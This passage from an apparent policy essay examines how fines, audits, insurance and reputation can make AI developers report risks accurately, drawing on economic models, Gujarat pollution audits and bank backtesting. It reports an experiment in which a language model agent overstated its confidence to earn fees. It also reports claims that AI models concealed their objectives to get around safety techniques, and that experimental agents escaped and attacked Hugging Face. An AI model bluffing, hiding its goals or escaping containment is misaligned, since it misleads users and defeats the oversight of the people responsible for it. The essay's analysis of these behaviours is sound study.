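The reputation condition assumes that the overseer can prove a report was dishonest. Often the overseer can see only that a report turned out to be wrong, and the more it trusts the sender, the more willing it is to forgive the mistake. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyzed a case like this in *The Confidence Game*, though their sender is an AI agent reporting how likely it is to complete a task, not a company reporting on its models.

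In each of two rounds, the agent privately learns whether it will probably succeed and reports high or low confidence. A user then either pays the agent a fee to do the task or does it without help, which takes more effort but always succeeds. The user sees how well the agent performs only after delegating. Some agents are always honest, while strategic ones try to earn as much in fees as they can.

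Arghal and colleagues proved that strategic agents are never fully honest in either round when their reports affect what they earn. If the user believed the agents were fully honest, the user would blame any failure on bad luck. An agent could then bluff without penalty, so it would bluff.

How much a strategic agent bluffs depends on what a failure would do to its reputation. If its reputation would survive, it claims high confidence in every task. If one failure would end the user's trust, it compares the fee it can earn now with the later fee it would lose by failing, multiplied by the chance of failing. This comparison is the reputation condition with one later period instead of many. If the present fee is larger, the agent always bluffs on hard tasks. Otherwise it bluffs some of the time, and more often when the user trusts it more.

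An agent may also claim low confidence in a task it could do, but only if the user believes that most agents are strategic. Honest agents report high confidence in easy tasks, so reporting low confidence can look better than reporting high confidence only if strategic agents outnumber honest ones.

The experiments put a large language model in the agent's place and gave the model its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence in 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, which is less than the theory predicts. In situations where a strategic agent should always have bluffed, the model bluffed 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how much the user trusted it. It expected the user to accept a high-confidence report 68% of the time, when the user would always have done so.

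In a second test, the language model estimated its own accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions. When asked directly, it was overconfident, with average confidence of 82% and accuracy of 73%. The game's incentives doubled this gap. They also halved the difference between its average confidence in right and wrong answers, from 28.5 to 13.9 percentage points, which made its confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right.

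Arghal and colleagues then calculated that, given the measured bluffing, a user who believed every report would lose 68% of the benefit that an honest agent would have provided. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed could recover only 29% of that loss, because the other 71% came from information that the reports no longer contained. When every agent was strategic but more than 73% of them were highly able, users who believed everything did better than sophisticated users with mistaken beliefs about the agents, because the sophisticated users turned down too much good help.

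Reputation may restrain a company more than it restrained the agents in the model. Companies keep records, and their employees sometimes talk, so investigators can occasionally prove that a company knew its report was wrong. The agents face no such investigation. Only a failed task can count against them, and an honest agent might also fail.

### One report for investors and regulators

A developer's public risk report also reaches investors, who may reward the same capabilities that worry a regulator. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons compared what a sender would tell each of two such readers privately with what it would tell both in public.

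Suppose an AI model is either strong or weak, and nobody outside the developer can check which. If investors believe the model is strong, the developer gains 30 if they are right, but only 10 if they are wrong, because customers soon find out. If the regulator believes it is strong, the developer loses 20 to extra supervision, whether or not the belief is true.

| True capability | Gain from investors if it claims "strong" | Cost from the regulator | Net effect of a public claim |
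|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Weak | 10 | 20 | −10 |

If the developer could report to each reader privately, it would always tell investors that the model was strong and the regulator that it was weak, so neither would learn anything. In public, it has to make the same claim to both, which gives it a reason to be honest. If its model is strong, it says so, because investors' enthusiasm outweighs the burden of extra supervision. It admits to a weak model because the burden would then outweigh the enthusiasm. Farrell and Gibbons called this mutual discipline. Frank Gigler used the same idea in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (1994) to explain why investors can believe companies' unaudited good news. A company that exaggerates demand for its product to impress investors may also attract competitors.

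A discount can upset this balance. If the regulator decides that claims of great capability are mostly hype and responds to them less, what a developer loses by making one might fall from 20 to 8. A developer with a weak model still gains 10 from investors, so it claims to have a strong one. Every developer now makes the same claim, which no longer tells investors or the regulator whose models are strong. The regulator's assumption about hype becomes true because the regulator acted on it. Overreacting also does damage, because if the loss rises to 40, developers with strong models claim to have weak ones.

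Adding a second audience can also lead a developer to lie when it would otherwise have been honest. Suppose a regulator checks confidential reports well enough that a developer gains 5 by telling the truth rather than lying, whether its model is strong or weak. If the report were public, a developer with a weak model would exaggerate, because it would gain 10 from investors and lose only 5 with the regulator. Farrell and Gibbons called this subversion. Making a report public therefore helps when the developer would have lied to the regulator in private, but can do harm when it would have told the truth. Either could be true of California's confidential summaries, depending on how well the state can check them.

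Mutual discipline also needs a claim that one reader rewards and the other punishes. A claim that a model is powerful fits this description, because it pleases investors but might worry a regulator. A claim that the model's safeguards work does not, because investors, customers and regulators would all like it to be true. A developer can therefore please investors by saying that its model is extremely capable, and reassure the regulator by adding that it is well controlled.

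### Companies that paid tax on invented profits

Corporate taxes provide evidence of how companies report when they want investors to see large profits and the tax authority to see small ones. In *How Much Will Firms Pay for Earnings That Do Not Exist?* (2004), Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew studied 27 companies that restated their accounts after US securities regulators accused them of fraud. Many had included the invented profits in their tax returns. Together, the 27 companies paid about $320 million in tax on $3.36 billion of overstated earnings, or roughly 9.5 cents per dollar.

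These companies could have reported different figures to investors and the tax authority. One likely reason they didn't is that a large gap between the two might have raised suspicion, and paying the tax let them keep their false figures consistent. In the terms of the last example, the tax of 9.5 cents on the dollar was less than the companies expected to gain from investors.

Because all 27 companies were accused of fraud, the study can't show how many others the tax deterred. But it does show that companies can file false reports even when doing so costs them money. An overseer shouldn't assume that an AI company's claim of great capability is true just because the claim invites regulation, since the company might accept regulation in exchange for a higher valuation.

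### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors, became public on October 26. In it, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The risk section took up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. It ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

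The length of this section is poor evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its technology is. US investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus, while listing an unnecessary risk does the company little harm, so every company has a reason to list whatever might go wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but the passages that Nolan quotes give no probability of catastrophe, so they contain no figure that an overseer could raise or lower by ten points.

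Readers therefore disagreed about whether the prospectus was alarming. Mills described its warnings as extreme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had downplayed the danger "quite a lot" to sound more like a normal company. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan was recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Investors may see this as a reason to buy the shares, and regulators may see it as a reason to watch the company more closely. Anthropic made the statement publicly anyway, as a developer with a strong model does in the two-reader example.

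Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing said little about the risks to anyone else, and argued that AI needs a second prospectus. Investors can sue when a prospectus misleads them about what they could lose, so a company will write it with those losses in mind. Harm to other people matters in a prospectus mainly when it might lead to lawsuits, new regulation or lost sales. A regulator that used the prospectus as a safety assessment would be relying on a document written to inform investors about risks to their money.

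Some of the specific admissions are more useful. Anthropic said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". If that happens, honest assessments will be wrong more often, and overseers will find it harder to tell a mistake from a lie, as in Benabou and Laroque's model. Anthropic also said its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine.

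State agencies can compare these statements with the risk summaries Anthropic must send them. If Anthropic warned investors about a risk but left it out of a summary, an official could ask why. Having publicly traded shares probably also raises V, since investors can sell them within hours of a damaging revelation. But a company about to sell shares gains unusually much from looking good, and that is when an opportunist in Sobel's model would use its credibility to deceive.

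### The states' lawsuits over OpenAI's safety claims

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separate suits in their own courts but coordinated them and share lawyers. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also allege that it broke a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

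OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The allegations may all date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states said it was far from clear that the current version was any less dangerous.

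According to *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026), the states say OpenAI deceptively advertised ChatGPT as able to do the work of "a team of PhD-level experts" without human oversight, and deceptively claimed to put safety first. Readers with opposed interests do little to restrain this combination of claims, because customers and investors have reason to welcome both. The Florida Attorney General, who had sued OpenAI in June, directly connected the alleged deception to investors, attributing the company's rise in value from about $17 billion to over $850 billion in less than four years to "a web of deceit".

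California's attorney general filed another suit in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had gotten onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

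This case shows how much q can depend on luck. A false assurance about containment may be exposed only if an escaped agent does something that an outsider notices. California says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knows of. If the allegations are right, the chance that any one of these incidents would have exposed a misleading assurance was probably low.

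The California Attorney General argues that the July attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, and cites the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. This legal argument is reasonable, since a company that understands a hazard has less excuse for ignoring it. But other developers may learn that a public warning can become evidence against them. They would then be staying quiet to avoid looking negligent, whereas Morris's adviser worries about looking biased.

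The suits at least single out one company for what it said and did. If officials and customers instead conclude that all AI companies lie about safety, even a truthful developer will have little trust to lose, lowering V for OpenAI's competitors too.

The eight states want OpenAI to adopt verified testing of its models and promptly disclose any escapes. Arkansas has also asked its court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until independent monitors verify that its safeguards are adequate. Such an order would raise q for OpenAI's later assurances, because outsiders could discover a false assurance before anybody was attacked.

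## Audits and penalties that make accurate reporting pay

A fine can restrain a developer that has little reputation to protect. Suppose a false report gains the developer G, the overseer discovers and proves the falsehood with probability q, and the developer then pays a fine of F. Accurate reporting pays when

G ≤ q × F

This is the reputation condition with a fine in place of lost trust, and a developer that faces both losses has to count both.

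If a false report gains the developer $20 million, a $20 million fine is enough only when the overseer is certain to catch the false report. If the overseer catches one false report in ten, the fine has to be at least $200 million. If it catches one in a hundred, the fine has to be at least $2 billion. More audits raise the chance of catching a false report, but that chance is lower than the audit rate when auditors miss some false reports.

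### Matching the fine to the size of the lie

A flat fine deters small lies better than large ones. Suppose a developer gains $1 million for each point it takes off its reported risk, it can plausibly take off up to 20 points, and the overseer catches a tenth of false reports. A flat fine of $100 million then costs a dishonest developer $10 million on average. Understating the risk by 5 points would lose the developer an average of $5 million, but understating it by 20 would gain it an average of $10 million.

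A fine that rises with the square of the gap has the opposite weakness. The first point of understatement costs almost nothing, so the developer always understates a little. If the fine is f × (m − t)², the misstatement cost k in the earlier formulas is q × f, so doubling the audit rate has the same effect as doubling the fine. A fine of just over $10 million per point would avoid both problems here, because each point of understatement would cost the developer slightly more on average than it gained.

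Once penalties deter false reports, a safety margin does harm. In the earlier example with a clearance threshold of 50, a margin of 10 would fail every developer between 40 and 50, or 10 in every 100, without preventing any false clearances.

### Auditing the reports that ask for something

In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend analyzed deals in which one side can learn the other's true position only by paying to check it, a problem known as costly state verification. In the standard example, a loan, the lender checks the books only of borrowers who say they can't repay the agreed sum. Borrowers gain nothing by repaying money they could have kept, so checking those who repay would be a waste.

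An overseer can do the same with risk reports. Suppose it can carry out ten audits among 100 developers, whose true risks are spread evenly, and it clears those that report 50 or less. If it audits at random, each false report has a 10% chance of being audited. A developer that wants clearance has no reason to falsely report a risk above 50, so the overseer can audit only the 50 or so developers that report 50 or less. This raises the chance to 20% and lowers the fine needed to deter a $20 million gain from $200 million to $100 million.

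Which reports "ask for something" depends on the reader. A committee that hands out money for defensive research should audit the alarming ones.

Audits deter false reports only if the overseer carries them out. Suppose an audit costs $1 million, and catching a false report is worth $20 million to the overseer. An audit is then worth its cost only if at least 5% of reports are false. If every developer told the truth, the overseer would be tempted to stop auditing, and developers would start to lie again. If the overseer decides anew each year how often to audit, about 5% of reports end up false, and the overseer audits just often enough to leave developers indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

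Raising the fine doesn't help this overseer much. Doubling it from $200 million to $400 million lets the overseer halve its audit rate from 10% to 5%, but the share of false reports stays at 5% because it depends on what audits cost and what they are worth. If a law fixed the audit rate slightly above 10%, no developer would gain by lying, even with a $200 million fine. This is the strongest argument for writing audits into a statute instead of leaving them to an agency's judgment each year.

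### Audits that can miss a lie

An audit without a penalty may not deter underreporting. If a developer with a true risk of 60 reports 40 and the audit reveals the true figure, the overseer acts on 60. The developer is no worse off than if it had been honest, so it may as well underreport and hope to avoid detection.

Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, found that a cruder inspection can work better. Their model has no fines, and the sender always wants to look as good as possible. An inspection that reveals the truth led to no useful communication, for the reason just given, but one that reveals only whether the sender's claim is false led to some at the same cost. A reader who knows only that a claim is false has to treat the sender as a typical liar, which can be much worse for the sender than the truth.

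When developers want to look safe and true risks are evenly spread, the best outcome in Sadakane and Tam's model divides developers into three groups. The safest make precise, true claims of low risk. The most dangerous copy those claims, so the overseer inspects some of the precise claims at random. Developers in the middle make a vague but true claim, which the overseer never inspects. They don't copy the safest developers because, if caught, they would be taken for the most dangerous ones.

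Vagueness isn't always a sign that a developer is hiding something, because developers in the middle are similar enough that telling them apart isn't worth the cost of an inspection. In the model's best outcome, what the overseer learns from inspections is worth exactly what they cost, so their entire net benefit comes from deterring lies.

In related models that Sadakane and Tam describe, lies are detected with a fixed probability and the overseer doesn't choose when to inspect. Balbuzanov showed in 2019 that complete honesty is possible in such a model if the bias is small enough and the probability is intermediate. Dziuda and Salas found in 2018 a pattern closer to the one above, in which senders with the worst news claim to have the best and the others tell the truth.

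Real audits also flag some honest developers. Suppose an audit catches 80% of false reports but wrongly flags 10% of true ones. Lying then adds only 70 percentage points to an audited developer's chance of being fined. If 10% of reports are audited, the fine needed to deter a $20 million gain from lying is about $286 million, compared with $200 million if audits were perfect. And if 5% of reports are false, about 70% of the developers flagged by audits told the truth. An overseer that relies on rare audits and large fines therefore needs a second, more careful review before it fines anyone.

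### Fines under the AI laws

Under *California Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that makes a prohibited false or misleading statement faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

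New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same limits, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

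| | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters if detection is certain | Largest gain it deters at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million for a first violation | $100,000 for a first violation |
| EU | 3% of annual revenue (at least €15 million) | 3% of revenue | 0.3% of revenue |

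Even with certain detection, none of the American fines could deter a company from making a single false statement that would gain it $20 million. California's original $10 million fine wouldn't have either. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, just large enough to face the heaviest state duties, takes in about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine for a first violation is less than that. The company might gain $20 million, about two weeks' revenue, by launching a model a little earlier.

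The maximum European fine rises with a company's revenue. At 10% detection, it would deter any company with over about $6.7 billion in revenue from misreporting to gain $20 million. But a larger company also gains more from an early launch. The maximum fine is about 11 days of revenue, so at 10% detection it deters misreporting only when the gain is less than roughly one day of revenue.

A prosecutor might count one false claim as several violations if the company repeated it in several documents. But at a 10% detection rate, deterring the $20 million gain would take 200 violations at California's maximum penalty. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith lowers q further, because it isn't enough for the state to show that the company was wrong.

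California can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. The threat of a fine makes the company's promises more believable, but it gives the company a reason to promise less, because a framework that commits to "appropriate testing" is much harder to violate than one that names the tests.

If these laws make developers report accurately, they will do so mostly through losses other than the fine. A developer caught in a false report may lose customers, its share price may fall, and investors may sue. State officials can also sue under consumer protection law, as the suits against OpenAI show, and may ask a court to halt testing or withdraw a model. Such an order removes the gain from misreporting, so it doesn't have to be scaled to the company's size.

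Whistleblowers can raise q without any audit. If ten employees know that a report is false, and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authorities, the state has a 40% chance of hearing about it. The fine needed to deter a $20 million gain is then $50 million instead of $200 million. SB 53 protects employees who disclose violations to the attorney general or a federal authority, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. Amendments to the bill removed that protection for contractors. Illinois goes further for employees by requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, give the reporting employee monthly updates, and send directors and officers a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

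Private lawsuits could also help, but lawmakers have mostly ruled them out. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private suits under their acts, while California has no express bar and lets employees sue over retaliation.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor had to visit the plant three times, measure its water and air pollution, and send a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court also required audit teams to have qualified members and renew their certification every two years. It barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

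But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to auditors and plants, an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants in the study that reported paying anything paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

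The regulator believed that inaccurate reporting made these audits useless for enforcement, so it barely used them, and its review was mostly a formality. Industry sued to have the audits abolished because the regulator wasn't following up on them, but lost. In the model's terms, the regulator had reduced the weight, w, nearly to zero.

In the model, a developer has no reason to falsify a report that the overseer ignores, but Gujarat's auditors falsified such reports for two reasons. Measuring pollution was expensive, so inventing a reading was the cheapest way to meet the filing requirement. A reading above the limit could also still lead to a fine or a closure order.

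Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants over two years, 2009 and 2010. The change had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, which was enough to cover a real audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
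- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 73% of these plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Auditors had reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

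A threshold produces this same bunching in the model, and a fixed correction could have recovered little of the lost information. When most auditors report nearly the same number, no multiplier can separate the clean plants from the dirty ones. If the regulator had scaled every particle reading up by just over a third, any reading above 75% of the limit would have counted as a violation. Only the 20% of plants with lower readings would have passed, although 41% truly complied, so at least a fifth of all the plants would have failed despite being clean enough.

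The new system removed most of the distortion. The table compares what auditors reported with what the back-checks found for all the pollutants in the study.

| Auditors' reports compared with back-checks | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings reported as within the limit | 29 percentage points | 5 points |
| Extra readings reported just under the limit | 27 percentage points | 9 points |
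| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where it was assigned and checked than at plants that had hired it. The difference therefore didn't arise simply because better auditors moved to the new system.

Plants then polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to believe the new audits. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because accurate reports changed behavior where a penalty was likely to follow. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over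 the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

The size of the average reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it roughly halves when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the researchers suspected that these included some of the worst polluters.

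The experiment also can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the plants received them as a package. There are hints that accuracy pay and back-checks each mattered. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when accuracy pay began. By the end, auditors who had recently been back-checked were also reporting more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realized a check could happen there too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, auditors could keep a flat fee without reporting more accurately. Even with checks, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned to plants.

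A $350 difference in pay could keep an auditor honest because the auditor had little to gain from a false report. The whole job sold for less than $500. An AI developer with $20 million at stake could offer an auditor far more than that, as a bribe or as years of future work.

In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state, using software so that neither the auditor nor the regulator can choose who audits whom. Plants now pay a fixed price for audits.

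### Random auditors, targeted inspections

Random inspections do not always help much. In a companion to the Gujarat experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate at which the regulator's own staff inspected some plants and chose the timing and targets of the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The regulator found fewer extreme polluters through the random visits than when it chose which plants to inspect. When it chose, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model of these choices, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor, so better monitoring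 would have reduced emissions further.

The two studies are compatible because they address different decisions. Companies shouldn't choose their own inspectors, and random assignment prevents that. But the regulator's suspicions are useful for deciding which companies to inspect. For AI, an agency could assign auditors by lottery but send extra ones after a tip from an employee, a string of incidents, or an unusually reassuring report about a very capable model. A few random checks would still be useful, because a company that knows what arouses suspicion can learn to avoid it.

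### Illinois's audits and the White House accord

Illinois passed the first American law that requires audits of this kind for AI. The state House approved SB 315 by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the law. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

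Illinois law fixes the audit rate at 100%, so the state can't stop checking when reports look honest. The remaining weaknesses are that an auditor may miss a false statement and that the fine is small. If the auditor catches half of all false statements, it takes a $40 million fine to deter one that would gain a developer $20 million, but Illinois allows only $1 million for a first violation.

The auditor's report, as DLA Piper (2026) describes it, covers whether the developer has complied with the law's provisions on safety frameworks, and makes recommendations. An auditor can establish quite well whether a company ran the tests it promised, but will find it much harder to tell whether the true risk was 20 or 40. A company with a loose framework could pass every audit and still report too little risk.

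The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did in Gujarat. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that neither side may have any other financial interest in the other and that payment can't depend on the result. This prevents a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year after an unfavorable one.

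Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from one developer, expects a critical report to end the contract, and gives each future year 0.9 times the weight of the one before. A critical report would then cost it the equivalent of $9 million in future profit. If the state would detect a falsely favorable report one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $90 million to make honesty more profitable, and that may be more than the auditor is worth. The auditor also can't easily replace a lost client, because there are so few large AI developers.

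Still, an AI auditor's mistakes would attract more attention than those of a pollution auditor in Surat, and a prominent firm has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues thought reputation works better in concentrated markets, though they added that, judging from recent American history, it wasn't enough without oversight. Illinois would probably learn a lot by paying a second team to repeat a sample of each auditor's work without warning.

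A federal promise followed in September 2026. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
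- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It creates no new legal requirements, so F in the condition above is zero unless another law supplies it. One might, since a company that advertised its commitment to outside audits and then didn't have them could face the kind of deception claim that the states have brought against OpenAI. The board committee could matter more than it seems, because its records would show later investigators what the company knew when it made a claim.

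### How much an audit lets outsiders believe

A company can call almost anything an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organization, including models it uses only internally.

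Level 1 is the best current practice, in which some developers give outside evaluators confidential access, as Anthropic has done with METR. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at Level 4. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organizationally feasible.

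For now, even a good AI audit leaves some chance that a determined company has fooled the auditor, so an overseer shouldn't treat an audited report as certain. It could base its discount on the audit levels, publishing a higher weight for claims that passed a more demanding audit. This would apply Frankel and Kartik's advice to rely less on evidence that is easy to manipulate, and would reward a developer for giving auditors more access. The weight should also fall as an audit ages. Brundage and colleagues point out that a change to the model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

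Paying auditors for each violation they catch can discourage them from investing in better methods. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, modeled a government that can't tell good auditors from bad ones. AI companies in the model can, and they know how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. A company with a good auditor behaves safely, so the auditor finds no violations, earns nothing, and has no reason to pay for better methods.

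Bova et al. recommend paying auditors every time unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found. Similarly, the Gujarat bonus rewarded readings that matched the back-check, whether they were high or low. The Bova et al. proposal requires a government that can find out what auditors missed. It was also less effective in the model with only about ten AI companies, which is closer to the real number of frontier developers than the 50 in the main version.

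### Who should choose the auditor

Many proposals for private oversight of AI let developers choose their own verifiers. In one group of plans, they choose among private organizations that the state licenses to certify AI companies. Gillian Hadfield developed this idea as "regulatory markets", and supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than agencies and can keep up with it. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five such organizations, and that a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to retain one. The essay objects that verifiers that depend on developers for income have a financial reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies face the same conflict because bond issuers usually pay them.

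Brundage and colleagues share the worry but would keep private auditors. They want companies to disclose financial ties, and they want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a public "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

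Gujarat's solution is more direct. A levy on large developers could pay for audits, and a lottery could assign the auditors. But learning how an AI company works takes time, so reassigning auditors every year would waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where starting with a new client is expensive. A lottery also sends some developers a weak auditor unless all the accredited ones are competent, which they may not be in such a young field. Neither problem seems serious enough to justify letting each company pick its own auditor.

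The Institute for Law and AI prefers to make developers buy liability insurance. Unlike an auditor, which keeps its fee even if it misses a danger, an insurer may have to pay for the damage. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in insured losses, but persuades its insurer that the chance is 1%. The insurer then undercharges by $10 million a year, so it has reason to investigate and to hire auditors who will tell it the truth. Lying would also be risky for the developer, because an insurer can often refuse to pay a claim if the customer misrepresented the risk.

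Insurance works less well for the largest risks. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and an accident that would do $50 billion of damage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, while the expected total damage is $50 million, so the insurer would spend at most $1 million a year on precautions. The insurer also bases premiums on what courts will make the developer pay, which can be much less than the harm when victims can't prove what caused it.

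Competition is a further concern because developers would choose their insurers too, and an insurer that underprices a rare disaster can look profitable for years before it has to pay a claim. There is little past data to show which insurer has the price right. Some insurers may not want to cover AI risks at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding these risks from their policies. A requirement to buy insurance would achieve little if the policies excluded the catastrophes that regulators worry about most.

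## Banks whose own risk estimates are multiplied by the supervisor

Large banks estimate how much they could lose on their trading, and supervisors multiply the estimate to decide how much capital each bank needs. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Banks usually find it more expensive than borrowing, so they have a reason to report less risk. Checking these estimates takes much less work than checking the audits in Gujarat, where engineers had to revisit a plant, because a bank's trading results arrive the next day.

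### One bad day in a hundred

Banks express trading risk as "value at risk". Suppose a bank's daily trading results average zero, follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of $10 million. The bank will lose more than $23.3 million on about one day in 100, so its one-day value at risk, at the 99% level, is $23.3 million. In a year of 250 trading days, it should expect two or three losses larger than that. Value at risk doesn't show whether those losses would be $24 million or $2 billion.

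In 1996 the Basel Committee, through which supervisors from major economies agree on common standards, let banks use their own models to set their capital for trading risk. A bank converted its one-day loss estimate to a ten-day one, typically by multiplying it by the square root of ten, or about 3.16. The supervisor then multiplied the result by at least 3. The bank above would need $23.3 million × 3.16 × 3, or about $221 million.

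The minimum multiplier of 3 applied no matter how good a bank's model was, so it worked partly like an engineer's safety factor. But it also strengthened the incentive to understate risk, because each $1 million a bank took off its one-day risk estimate reduced its required capital by about $9.5 million.

To counter that incentive, the Basel Committee told banks in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) to count their breaches, the days when they lost more than their estimate. Every quarter, the number of breaches in the last 250 trading days put the bank in one of three zones. The last two columns of the table show how often a bank would land in each zone if its model were accurate, and if its model's estimates covered only 97% of days.

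| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | Accurate model | 97% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89% | 13% |
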